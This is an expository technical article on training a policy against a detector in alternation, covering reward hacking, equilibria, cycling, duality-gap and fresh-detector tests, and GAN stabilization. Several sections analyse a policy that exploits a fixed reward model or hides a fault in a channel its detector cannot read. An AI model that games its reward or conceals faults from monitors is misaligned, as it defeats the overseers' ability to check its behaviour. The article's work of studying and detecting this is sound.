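# Convergence and cycling when a policy and its detector are optimized in alternation

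## The game between a policy and its detector

Machine learning engineers often train a model, called the policy, using the judgements of another model or a rule, called the detector. The policy may be a chatbot and the detector a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the policy may be an image generator and the detector a classifier that separates real photographs from generated ones. Engineers often update the two in alternation, training the policy with the detector fixed, then retraining the detector on the policy's new behaviour, and repeating. This process may settle on the behaviour its designers intended, settle on behaviour that merely passes the detector, or never settle. Game theory has terms for these outcomes, and a game with two moves per side can show most of them.

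### Why retrain the detector

A policy trained for long enough against a fixed detector tends to exploit the detector's errors, because exploiting an error can raise the score just as a real improvement can. The score then rises but the quality does not, which is usually called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a problem of distribution shift. A reward model may predict well on the kind of answers it learned from, but that does not guarantee it will predict well on the answers an optimised policy produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this shift grows during training, because the reward model learned from the starting policy's outputs and the current policy keeps moving away from them.

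The obvious fix is to retrain the detector as the policy changes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) compared a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy, using small language models on mathematics problems. With the fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on the standard MATH500 test set fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

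They did have outside help from a rule-based answer checker, which picked out correct answers for the reward model to learn from. When that checker accepts an answer, it is right about 96% of the time. A loop without such a checker needs another source of labels, and other results are less encouraging. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining every round reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining the reward model on newly discovered bad behaviours did not prevent reward hacking.

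### Objectives, best responses and equilibria

The policy and the detector are players in a game. Each has a set of strategies (in practice, the possible settings of its weights) and a payoff that depends on what both sides do. The game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The standard GAN objective is zero-sum because both networks are trained on a single number that measures how well the discriminator separates real from generated images. The discriminator is trained to raise that number and the generator to lower it.

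Many loops are not zero-sum. In Cooper, the policy is rewarded for high scores and the reward model for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so a high score on a correct answer benefits both, and their objectives conflict only over wrong answers that score well. The payoffs also don't sum to zero when the policy has its own task as well as a detector to evade. But if the detector can't affect the task score, subtracting that score from the detector's payoff doesn't change the detector's choices, so the game plays out exactly like a zero-sum one.

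A best response is a strategy that does best against the other side's current strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing alone. Every game with finitely many moves has one if the players can randomise.

A Stackelberg equilibrium results when one side, the leader, commits first, knowing that the other side, the follower, will see the commitment and play its best response. Committing first can raise the leader's payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which the leader gets 2 at the Nash equilibrium and 3.5 by committing to an even mix of two actions. The monograph also describes training on human feedback as a game of this kind. The designer who chooses the reward model is the leader, the policy's optimiser is the follower, and reward hacking is the follower's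 best response to a badly chosen reward model.

Alternating optimization somewhat resembles both Nash and Stackelberg play, but it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium of either kind. A side that trains to convergence against a frozen opponent acts like a Stackelberg follower. The frozen opponent is not a Stackelberg leader, however, because its strategy is a best response to an earlier strategy and was not chosen in anticipation of the reply. If full best responses stop changing, which may not happen, the loop has reached a Nash equilibrium, at least among the strategies that training can find.

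### A fault in one of two channels

Suppose a policy hides a fault in channel A or channel B, and the detector can read only one channel. If the detector reads the channel with the fault, it catches the fault. The policy gains 1 if the fault escapes and loses 1 if the detector catches it, and the detector's payoffs are the reverse. This game is called matching pennies.

Start with both sides on A, where the detector catches the fault, and let each side play its best response in turn:

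1. The policy moves to B and escapes.
2. The detector moves to B and catches the fault.
3. The policy moves back to A and escapes.
4. The detector moves back to A and catches the fault.

Each of these moves was the best available, and after four of them the game is back where it began. No pair of fixed channels is stable, because in each of the four pairs one side gains by switching. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a learning method that can only produce deterministic strategies cannot represent the solution of this game and will cycle through the four pairs for as long as training runs.

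The solution is a mix. Let p be the probability that the policy hides the fault in A and q the probability that the detector reads A. The detector then catches the fault with probability

C(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The policy does best to use B every time if q is above ½, and A every time if q is below ½. The two options work equally well for it only when q = ½. The same reasoning applied to the detector gives p = ½. At this equilibrium C = ½, so the fault is still there and the detector catches it half the time.

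With optimal play, the catch rate is one half whichever player commits first. A policy that commits to p faces a catch rate equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is lowest when p is one half. A detector that commits to q gets a catch rate equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is highest when q is one half. More generally, Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide in zero-sum games where both orders of moving give the same value, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

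This assumes that the opponent knows the probability of each move but not which move was drawn. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) instead studies a zero-sum game in which the follower sees the leader's actual move. In the two-channel game, a policy that could see which channel the detector had opened would always escape, and a detector that could see where the fault went would always catch it. A deterministic network gives its opponent much the same advantage, because the opponent can learn what the network will do by training against a frozen copy.

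The intended behaviour is no fault at all, so an even mix of hiding places is presumably not what the designer wanted either. We can give the policy the option of leaving the fault out, with a payoff of 0, and raise the penalty for being caught from 1 to 3. Against a detector that mixes evenly, a fault now has an average payoff of (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the policy's best response is to leave it out. This holds as long as the detector reads each channel at least a quarter of the time, which makes the intended behaviour an equilibrium.

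Alternating best responses still do not reach the fault-free policy. Against a detector that reads only A, a fault in B earns 1 at no risk, however large the penalty for being caught. The policy therefore puts the fault in B, the detector switches to reading B, and the cycle resumes. The detector could prevent this by reading both channels or by choosing between them unpredictably. Even if the loop did reach the fault-free policy, the detector would have no faults left to learn from, so nothing in its training would keep it at the mix of A and B that made the fault unprofitable.

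### Four ways the loop can end

- It settles at the intended behaviour. The policy has dropped the fault, and a better detector would not find one either.
- It settles where only the detector is satisfied. The fault is still there, in a place the detector cannot read, and retraining does not help. In the example this would happen if the detector had no access to channel B.
- It cycles, returning again and again close to strategies that it has already used.
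- It becomes an arms race, in which each side beats all its earlier opponents and the next opponent beats it.

If the policy and the detector each have finitely many strategies, and each uses a fixed rule to respond only to the other's latest strategy, their alternation must eventually cycle unless it converges. An arms race, by contrast, requires a supply of new strategies, and each side must also retain its responses to old ones.

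Some runs look settled but aren't. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004), a study of competing populations in simulated evolution, describes one population getting so far ahead that all its opponents lose, so selection can no longer favor the better ones. A counter-move may exist, but nothing guides the losing side towards it. A detector that fails equally at everything could stall in the same way.

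When a run cycles, its result depends on whether we take the last iterate or the time average. The last iterate is the strategy held when training stops, and the time average is the mean of all the strategies held during training. In the two-channel game, the last detector reads one channel, so a policy retrained against it escapes every time. A detector drawn at random from the saved copies reads each channel half the time and catches half the faults, whatever the policy does. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the last iterate and the time average also differ under a broad family of smooth learning rules. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available moves, the time average under these rules approaches the equilibrium, while play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. Small gradient steps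 also circle in the simplest such games. A guarantee about the average is therefore useful only to someone who deploys the average, for instance by storing old detectors and picking one at random for each input. There is no general reason to expect that averaging the detectors' weights would produce the same mixed strategy.

### Telling the endings apart

When a single model is trained on a fixed objective, a flat loss curve is decent evidence that training has gone as far as it can. In alternation, a flat curve is very weak evidence of this because each side's score depends on its current opponent. In the two-channel cycle, the catch rate jumps between 0 and 1, but its average over a few rounds stays at one half, which is also its value at the equilibrium. An arms race can produce the same flat line if each side matches the other's gains. And if a detector consistently finds nothing, the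 policy may be clean or the detector may be missing its violations. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) call the loss curves of GANs largely uninformative because each network can undo the other's progress.

A more sophisticated score, such as regret, may not distinguish convergence from cycling. Regret measures how much more a player would have earned by always using the best single strategy in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that converging, cycling and even chaotic systems can all have equally low regret.

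The fresh-detector test involves freezing the policy, training a new detector on its outputs, and checking whether it finds anything the old one missed. This helps distinguish removal, where the information is gone, from concealment, where it is present but the current detector cannot read it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, define this distinction in testable terms for representations, the vectors of internal numbers a network uses to encode its inputs. They say an attribute has "leaked" if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance, and is "guarded" if nobody can. In one of their experiments, the adversary used in training scored 49.0%, where chance was 50%, but a fresh classifier of identical design scored 56.0%. A single successful classifier establishes concealment, but a failed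 one does not establish removal, because it may have been too weak or had too little data.

Grnarova and colleagues extend the idea to both sides with a quantity called the duality gap. In the notation of the two-channel game it is

gap(p, q) = max over q′ of C(p, q′) − min over p′ of C(p′, q).

The left-hand term is the catch rate of the best possible detector against the frozen policy, which a fresh detector estimates. The right-hand term is the catch rate of the frozen detector against the best possible policy. At the even mix, both terms are ½, so the gap is 0. At each of the four positions in the cycle, the terms are 1 and 0, so the gap is 1.

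In general, nobody can compute the gap exactly for neural networks. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Grnarova and colleagues approximate the gap by training worst-case opponents for a fixed number of steps, using separate data for the original training, for finding the opponents and for the final measurement. To save time, they start each opponent from the weights of the current one. This is sensible for monitoring, but a detector that starts from the old weights might keep some of the old blind spots, so a test for concealment has reason to train its detector from scratch.

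In the two-channel game, the gap stays at 1 throughout the cycle. When Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN that got stuck producing a single class of handwritten digit, the gap was also flat and above zero. A steady positive gap therefore shows that a run is away from equilibrium, but not whether it is stuck or cycling.

For that one needs the cross-play table, which sets every saved policy against every saved detector. Save both sides of the two-channel cycle after each full round, and compare them with an idealised arms race:

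| Policy saved after round | Cycle: detectors that catch it | Arms race: detectors that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 4 |

In both runs, each detector catches the policy it has just trained on and the next policy evades it, so the training logs would be identical. The runs differ only in pairings that never occurred during training, such as the first policy against the fourth detector.

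In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) built such a table from 20 saved generators and 20 saved discriminators from one GAN run. They scored each match by how often the discriminator misjudged a sample, real or generated, and averaged a generator's scores over all the discriminators to get its win rate. The win rate tracked training progress about as well as a standard image-quality score. But it is only meaningful relative to the saved discriminators, and if they all miss the same flaw, the table won't show it. When all the late detectors find nothing, the policy may be clean or it may have a well-concealed fault, and only a detector from outside the run can distinguish the two.

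Real tables are also messier than the one above. In simulated evolution, researchers expect an arms race to produce a smooth gradation and a regular cycle to produce diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots of this kind and found 8 with gradation, 4 that were mostly uniform, and none with regular bands. The other 10 had an irregular "tartan" pattern, which some researchers had taken as support for cycling. In Cartlidge and Bullock's own rock-paper-scissors simulations, both irregular cycling and random drift produced tartan. They advise supplementing the table with measurements specific to the problem, such as a record of which strategy each side used and when. In the two-channel game, this only requires logging the channel, but in a large network someone must first identify the channels.

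## Gradient steps taken in turn in the simplest zero-sum game

In the two-channel game, each side jumped straight to its best response. Neural networks usually change more gradually. Each update is a gradient step, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that improves the score fastest. To see what gradient steps do in the same game, let x = q − ½ be the distance of the detector's probability of reading A from an even mix, and let y = p − ½ be the same for the policy's probability of hiding the fault there. The catch rate is then

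C = ½ + 2xy.

The constants don't change the kind of motion, and neither do the limits on probabilities as long as play stays away from them. Dropping both leaves the payoff xy. The detector changes x to raise it, and the policy changes y to lower it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) reduces a GAN with a linear generator and a linear discriminator to the same payoff. The Dirac-GAN, a one-parameter model of GAN training, is closely related.

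### Circles, spirals and closed curves

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both sides move continuously, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the pair (x, y) moves around a circle forever. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares this to a mass on a spring. One side's strategy corresponds to the mass's position, the other's to its momentum, and the distance from equilibrium to the system's constant energy.

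A computer has to take steps of some finite size η. Suppose both sides update simultaneously, each responding to the other's old position:

x′ = x + ηy
y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding the two updates gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = ½, the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. Each step follows a tangent to the circle around the origin through the current point, so it ends outside that circle. A smaller step slows the outward spiral but does not stop it.

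In alternation, the policy responds to the detector's new position:

x′ = x + ηy
y′ = y − ηx′.

This small change stops the growth. To prove it, write the first line as x′ − x = ηy and multiply both sides by x′ + x. Then write the second as y′ − y = −ηx′ and multiply both sides by y′ + y:

x′² − x² = ηy(x′ + x)
y′² − y² = −ηx′(y′ + y).

Add the two and divide by η. The terms in x′y cancel, which leaves

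(x′² + y′²)/η + x′y′ = (x² + y²)/η + xy.

So the quantity (x² + y²)/η + xy is the same after every round. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version in which the strategies are vectors and the two sides can have different step sizes.

With η = ½ and a start at (1, 0), the next points are (1, −0.5), (0.75, −0.875) and (0.3125, −1.03125). All of these points satisfy 2(x² + y²) + xy = 2, the equation of an ellipse on which the distance from equilibrium varies between about 0.89 and 1.15.

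Each round of alternation is a linear map with determinant 1 and trace 2 − η² = 1.75. It moves the point around the ellipse by an angle θ with 2 cos θ = 1.75, or about 29 degrees, so a full trip around the ellipse takes about 12.4 rounds. After 12 rounds, the point is at roughly (0.92, 0.22), not far from where it began. Simultaneous updates from the same start would be 3.8 away from the equilibrium after the same number of rounds.

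### Regret and recurrence

Regret compares a player's earnings with those of a fixed strategy u, which need not be the best one in hindsight. Under alternation, each position of the policy meets two positions of the detector, one before the detector's update and one after. Bailey and colleagues count both, so the detector's regret after T rounds is

R(u) = Σ [2u·yₜ − (xₜ + xₜ₊₁)·yₜ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

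The detector's own update rule gives yₜ = (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/η. With this substitution, all the intermediate terms cancel and

R(u) = [(u − x₀)² − (u − x_T)²]/η ≤ (u − x₀)²/η.

The bound doesn't depend on T, and its derivation doesn't use the policy's update rule. The detector's regret therefore stays bounded for any fixed step size, whatever the policy does. In the run from (1, 0), the detector's regret for not having played the equilibrium strategy u = 0 never exceeds 2, although the run stays at least 0.89 from the equilibrium.

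When the strategies are long vectors, a single preserved quantity still allows many kinds of motion, so the standard tool is Poincaré's recurrence theorem. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) informally states that if a system preserves volume and all its paths stay bounded, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Unlike simultaneous steps, which expand volume, alternating steps preserve it because each half-step shifts one side's strategy by an amount that depends only on the other side's strategy, like sliding the cards in a deck sideways.

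Bailey and colleagues use this to prove recurrence for alternating gradient steps in every bilinear zero-sum game with unconstrained strategies. A bilinear payoff is linear in each side's strategy when the other's is fixed. Their condition is √(η₁η₂) ≤ 2/‖A‖, where η₁ and η₂ are the step sizes and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the payoff matrix A can stretch a vector. In the xy game with equal steps, this means η ≤ 2. The inequality needs to be strict, because at η = 2 their bound no longer limits the paths, and the run from (1, 0) goes to (1, −2), (−3, 4) and (5, −6) and keeps growing.

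Mertikopoulos and colleagues cover games with finitely many moves, where a strategy is a list of probabilities. Each player keeps a running total of what every move would have earned so far, then plays the mix that maximises this total minus a smooth penalty. They work in continuous time, where a player's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponents do. Their recurrence result covers games where some equilibrium mixes all the moves. In games without such an equilibrium, the moves that appear in no equilibrium fall to zero probability, and play keeps shifting among the rest unless the game has only one equilibrium and that equilibrium is a single pair of moves, in which case play converges. The result for these games needs a slightly stronger condition on the penalty.

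One such game is the version of the two-channel game in which the policy can leave the fault out and loses 3 when caught. If the detector gains whatever the policy loses, the policy leaves the fault out in every equilibrium. The probability of a fault therefore goes to zero under these learning rules, whereas alternating best responses cycle forever in the same game. However, the rules require the payoff that each hiding place would have given, including the ones the policy did not try.

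### Why the average can converge when the strategies do not

The update rule also gives a short proof that the time average converges in the xy game. Since yₜ = (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/η, the average of the policy's first T positions is

ȳ = (x_T − x₀)/(ηT).

The detector's position stays on the ellipse, so the numerator is bounded and the average shrinks towards 0 in proportion to 1/T. The same argument applies to x. In the run from (1, 0), the averages after 12 rounds are about −0.04 for x and −0.01 for y. When the updates are simultaneous, the numerator grows exponentially and the average also diverges, as Gidel and colleagues prove.

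*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits Freund and Schapire (1999) with showing that, in zero-sum games generally, the two players' combined regret controls how fast their average strategies approach equilibrium. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs they received cancel when the two regrets are added, leaving the duality gap of the average strategies.

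The analysis is harder when strategies are restricted to an allowed range, because a step that would leave the range has to stop at its edge. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that the average strategies under alternating steps still converge at rate 1/T if some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability and the step is small enough. In their numerical worst-case analysis, simultaneous steps appear limited to the slower rate 1/√T.

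The guarantee also assumes that the game stays the same. Fiez and colleagues study games whose payoffs change periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play is still recurrent, but its time average can miss the equilibrium. In the continuous xy game, multiplying the payoff by a factor that rises and falls changes only how fast play moves round the circle. If the factor is low at the same point on every lap, play spends more time near that point, which shifts the average towards it.

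An average strategy is useful in a bilinear game because the payoff against the average equals the average of the payoffs. With neural networks, this holds for the average of the detectors' outputs but not for the average of their weights. For example, a detector that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged when the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Averaging the two settings gives weights of (0, 0), with which the detector returns zero for every input.

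Averaging weights can still help in practice. Gidel and colleagues averaged the weights of GANs over training and measured the inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied images. The score rose from 7.90 to 8.47 for one combination of architecture and optimiser, but fell from 6.05 to 5.85 for another. Their convergence proofs cover neither case because they require each side's loss to be convex, which is generally not true of neural networks.

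### Answering the opponent's whole history

One remedy is fictitious play, in which each side plays its best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves, rather than to the latest strategy alone. George Brown proposed the method in 1951, and in the same year Julia Robinson proved that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

In the two-channel game, if the detector has read A in 60 of the first 100 rounds, the policy hides the fault in B, even if the detector read B in the latest round. Each side still plays one channel per round and keeps switching, so only the averages converge.

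Adding the fault-free option with the penalty of 3 gives a better result. The policy leaves the fault out whenever the detector's history includes each channel at least a quarter of the time. The fault can return if the detector later drifts towards one channel, but Robinson's theorem implies that the share of rounds with a fault tends to zero. The practical counterpart is to train each new policy against all saved detectors and each new detector against all saved policies.

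Nan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lazarsfeld and colleagues that fictitious play with alternating moves cannot, in the worst case, converge faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

### Looking ahead before stepping

Extragradient and optimistic updates make the last iterate itself converge in the xy game. An extragradient update first takes a trial step for both sides, measures the slopes at the trial point, and then goes back to the original point and takes the real step using those slopes. From (1, 0) with η = ½:

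1. The trial step leads to (1, −0.5).
2. At the trial point, the slopes tell x to move by −0.5 and y by −1, before multiplying by the step size.
3. The real step from (1, 0) therefore leads to (1 − 0.25, 0 − 0.5) = (0.75, −0.5).

The squared distance has fallen from 1 to 0.8125. Gidel and colleagues show that it shrinks by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ each round for any step size η below 1.

An optimistic update gets a similar effect without measuring the slopes twice. It assumes that the slope will change next round by as much as it changed last round, so it uses twice the current slope minus the previous one:

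xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2ηyₜ − ηyₜ₋₁
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 2ηxₜ + ηxₜ₋₁.

The first step has no earlier slope to use, so it is an ordinary simultaneous step, to (1, −0.5). The second goes to (0.5, −1), which is still farther from the origin than the start, but later steps move inward.

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) explains both methods as approximations of the proximal point method, which uses the slopes at the point where the step will end. In the xy game, that method divides the squared distance by 1 + η² each round, the same factor by which simultaneous steps multiply it. The method is rarely practical because finding the end point requires solving an equation at every step.

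| Update rule, from (1, 0) with step ½ | After one round | Squared distance after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | (1, −0.5) | 14.6 |
| Alternating | (1, −0.5) | 0.90 |
| Extragradient | (0.75, −0.5) | 0.083 |
| Optimistic | (1, −0.5) | 0.021 |

These figures assume exact slopes, but real training estimates them from small batches of data. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) notes that the noise in these estimates can stop extragradient and optimistic methods from converging, even in bilinear games, unless the method also reduces the noise or adjusts its step sizes.

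The order of updates can determine whether the last iterate converges. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies regret matching, in which a player chooses each move in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. Many game solvers, including the poker program Libratus, use regret matching with alternating updates. The paper's variant adds half of the latest round's regret as a forecast of the next round's. With alternating updates, its strategies converge to a single equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The paper also gives a game in which the same method, from the same starting point, never settles at equilibrium if the updates are simultaneous.

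It is less clear how fast the last iterate can converge. Some optimistic methods cut the error by a constant factor each round, but the known guarantees depend on the game's payoffs. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists as an open problem whether any method can converge this fast with a guarantee that depends only on the size of the game.

The rate of convergence also depends on what the players can observe. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers players who see only their own payoff after each round. The average iterate can converge at rate T^(−1/2), but no method in which each side learns separately can guarantee better than T^(−1/4) for the last iterate. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second. In the two-channel game, the last iterate is slower because the policy's two hiding places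 earn nearly the same as the detector approaches an even mix, so the policy needs more and more rounds to tell which is better. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* gives a method whose last iterate converges at rate t^(−1/2) when players can also see their opponent's moves. Engineers who run both sides of a training loop can usually log those moves.

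### Payoffs that curve

Most of these guarantees extend to convex-concave games, where the payoff is convex in the strategy of the side that lowers it and concave in the strategy of the side that raises it. Neural networks do not satisfy this, and Hsieh and colleagues show how little it takes to lose the guarantees. In their first example, y raises the payoff and x lowers it, and the payoff is

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

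for a small positive ε. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Over a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, and the two balance when r² = 4/3. Inside that circle play drifts outward, and outside it play drifts inward, so runs end up on a cycle close to it.

Extragradient and optimistic updates also get stuck in this cycle. Their inward pull weakens as the step size shrinks, but the drift towards the cycle does not. The proof also covers alternating versions of these methods, including those that update one side several times for each update of the other. It assumes that step sizes shrink during training, but Hsieh and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations with constant steps.

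A second example has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), with an unstable cycle around it that pushes noisy runs away. Taking time averages does not solve the problem, since the averages can converge to points where the gradients are not zero. Hsieh and colleagues do not regard such cycles as the main cause of failed GAN training, and they say that whether the cycles occur in large networks is an open question.

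A better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate stationary point, where neither side can improve its payoff by more than a small ε to first order. Approximate stationarity is a weaker requirement than equilibrium, yet finding such a point is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Earlier proofs needed constraints that tied one player's choices to the other's. The new proof applies when each player can choose freely within its own range, as a policy and a detector with separate weights do.

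They also connect the hardness to cycling. When a single model minimises a fixed loss, each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero, so the model can't return to earlier parameters. When two opposed players take gradient steps, no such quantity always improves.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, remove the need for an unproved assumption about PPAD. They prove that any algorithm that uses only the payoff's values and slopes at chosen points needs a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε or in the number of dimensions. Minimising a single non-convex function to the same standard takes only about 1/ε² evaluations. These are worst-case results for payoffs constructed to be hard. They rule out an efficient method that works for every policy and detector, but a particular pair may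 still settle quickly.

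## GANs and what made their training stable

GANs put the game between a policy and its detector to practical use. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 as a way to learn to generate new data, usually images. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores both real and generated images. GANs soon became known for being hard to train. Some runs oscillated or diverged, and others ended with a generator that produced very few distinct images.

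Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the objective as

L = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))],

where z is the random input, G(z) a generated image, x a real image, D the discriminator's score and E an average. The discriminator raises L by giving generated images higher scores than real ones, and the generator lowers it. The original GAN uses f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), whose slope at zero is f′(0) = ½.

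If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single Nash equilibrium, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of real data exactly and the discriminator scores every real image 0, meaning even odds. As Arora, Ge and colleagues explain in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), the usual argument for this assumes that the generator always faces the best possible discriminator. Under that assumption, lowering L reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In practice the discriminator gets only a few gradient steps at a time, which can keep the pair from settling. It also has a limited number of parameters, so the pair can settle while the generator's distribution still differs from the real one.

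### One generator parameter and one discriminator slope

Mescheder and colleagues study the settling problem in a GAN with two parameters, which they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number θ, and the discriminator's score is ψx, a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. The objective becomes f(ψθ) + f(0), and in continuous time the two parameters move at the rates

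dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ)ψ
dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)θ.

With f(t) = t, this is the xy game. Other choices of f change only how fast (θ, ψ) circles (0, 0), because θ² + ψ² remains constant.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator is flat, with ψ = 0. The slope ψ rises, since a positive slope gives the generated point a higher score than the real one. This pushes θ down towards 0. But the slope keeps growing as long as θ is above 0, so it is steepest, at ψ = 1, when the generator reaches its target at 0. The generator therefore passes through 0 at a speed of ½ and continues to −1, where the slope is back to zero. The second half of the cycle mirrors the first.

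When θ = 0, dψ/dt is zero whatever the slope. Real and generated points coincide, so a steep discriminator does exactly as well as a flat one, and training does not flatten it. Mescheder and colleagues think something similar happens with images. Real photographs probably occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A discriminator can slope steeply in the directions that lead off this surface, and if the generator is already perfect, no real or generated images lie off it to correct the slope. The slope then pushes the generator off the surface.

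### The eigenvalue test

Close to an equilibrium of a smooth game, the velocity of the parameters is approximately a matrix J times their displacement from the equilibrium. Each eigenvalue λ of J describes a component of the motion that changes as e^(λt). The real part of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. If every real part is negative, training converges from any start that is close enough. If any is positive, training generally moves away. If all are zero, the test is inconclusive.

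In the Dirac-GAN,

J = [0, −f′(0); f′(0), 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, or ±½i for the original loss. The test is therefore inconclusive, and it takes the constant value of θ² + ψ² to show that the pair never converges. A variant that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the non-saturating loss, has the same eigenvalues, yet in continuous time it does converge. It is very slow, however, with the distance shrinking like 1/√t.

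Now subtract a penalty (g/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective. This is a gradient penalty, because ψ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. It adds a term −gψ to the discriminator's motion and puts −g in the bottom right corner of J. The eigenvalues then solve λ² + gλ + f′(0)² = 0, so

λ = −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − f′(0)²).

With f′(0) = ½ and g = 0, the eigenvalues are again ±½i. With g = 1, the square root is zero and both eigenvalues are −½, so there is no more rotation.

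With simultaneous steps of size h, each round multiplies each component by 1 + hλ, so a component shrinks only if this factor has absolute value below 1. Without a penalty, the absolute value is √(1 + h²/4), which exceeds 1 for every step size.

| Penalty g | Eigenvalues | Motion near equilibrium | Simultaneous steps converge if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles | No step size works |
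| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Slow inward spiral | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Inward without rotation | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Very slow approach | 0.2 |

So a stronger penalty isn't always better. At g = 10, the penalty flattens the discriminator so quickly that the generator gets hardly any gradient to follow, and the slow part of the error shrinks about twenty times more slowly than at g = 1. (The best strength in this toy game says little about the best strength for images, where the scale is different.)

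The order of updates matters in larger games too. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with finite steps closely approximates continuous training on a slightly altered loss. With simultaneous steps in a zero-sum game, the alteration drives each side to increase the size of the other's gradient, which tends to destabilise training. Alternating steps with equal learning rates reverse this effect for the side that moves second. In the xy game, the two sides' effects then cancel, which is consistent with the closed curves that alternation produces.

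### Which methods settle

Mescheder and colleagues tried the popular remedies on the Dirac-GAN. "Converges" in this table means from a nearby start and with small enough steps.

| Method | What it changes | Result on the Dirac-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | – | Circles under alternation |
| Wasserstein GAN | Uses f(t) = t and caps the slope | Does not generally converge with a fixed number of discriminator steps |
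| WGAN-GP and DRAGAN | Pull the slope towards a fixed size above zero | Do not converge |
| Two time-scale updates | Give the two sides different learning rates | No sign of convergence in simulation |
| Instance noise | Adds random noise to real and generated points | Converges |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Pulls the slope towards zero | Converges |
| Consensus optimization | Penalises large gradients on both sides | Converges |

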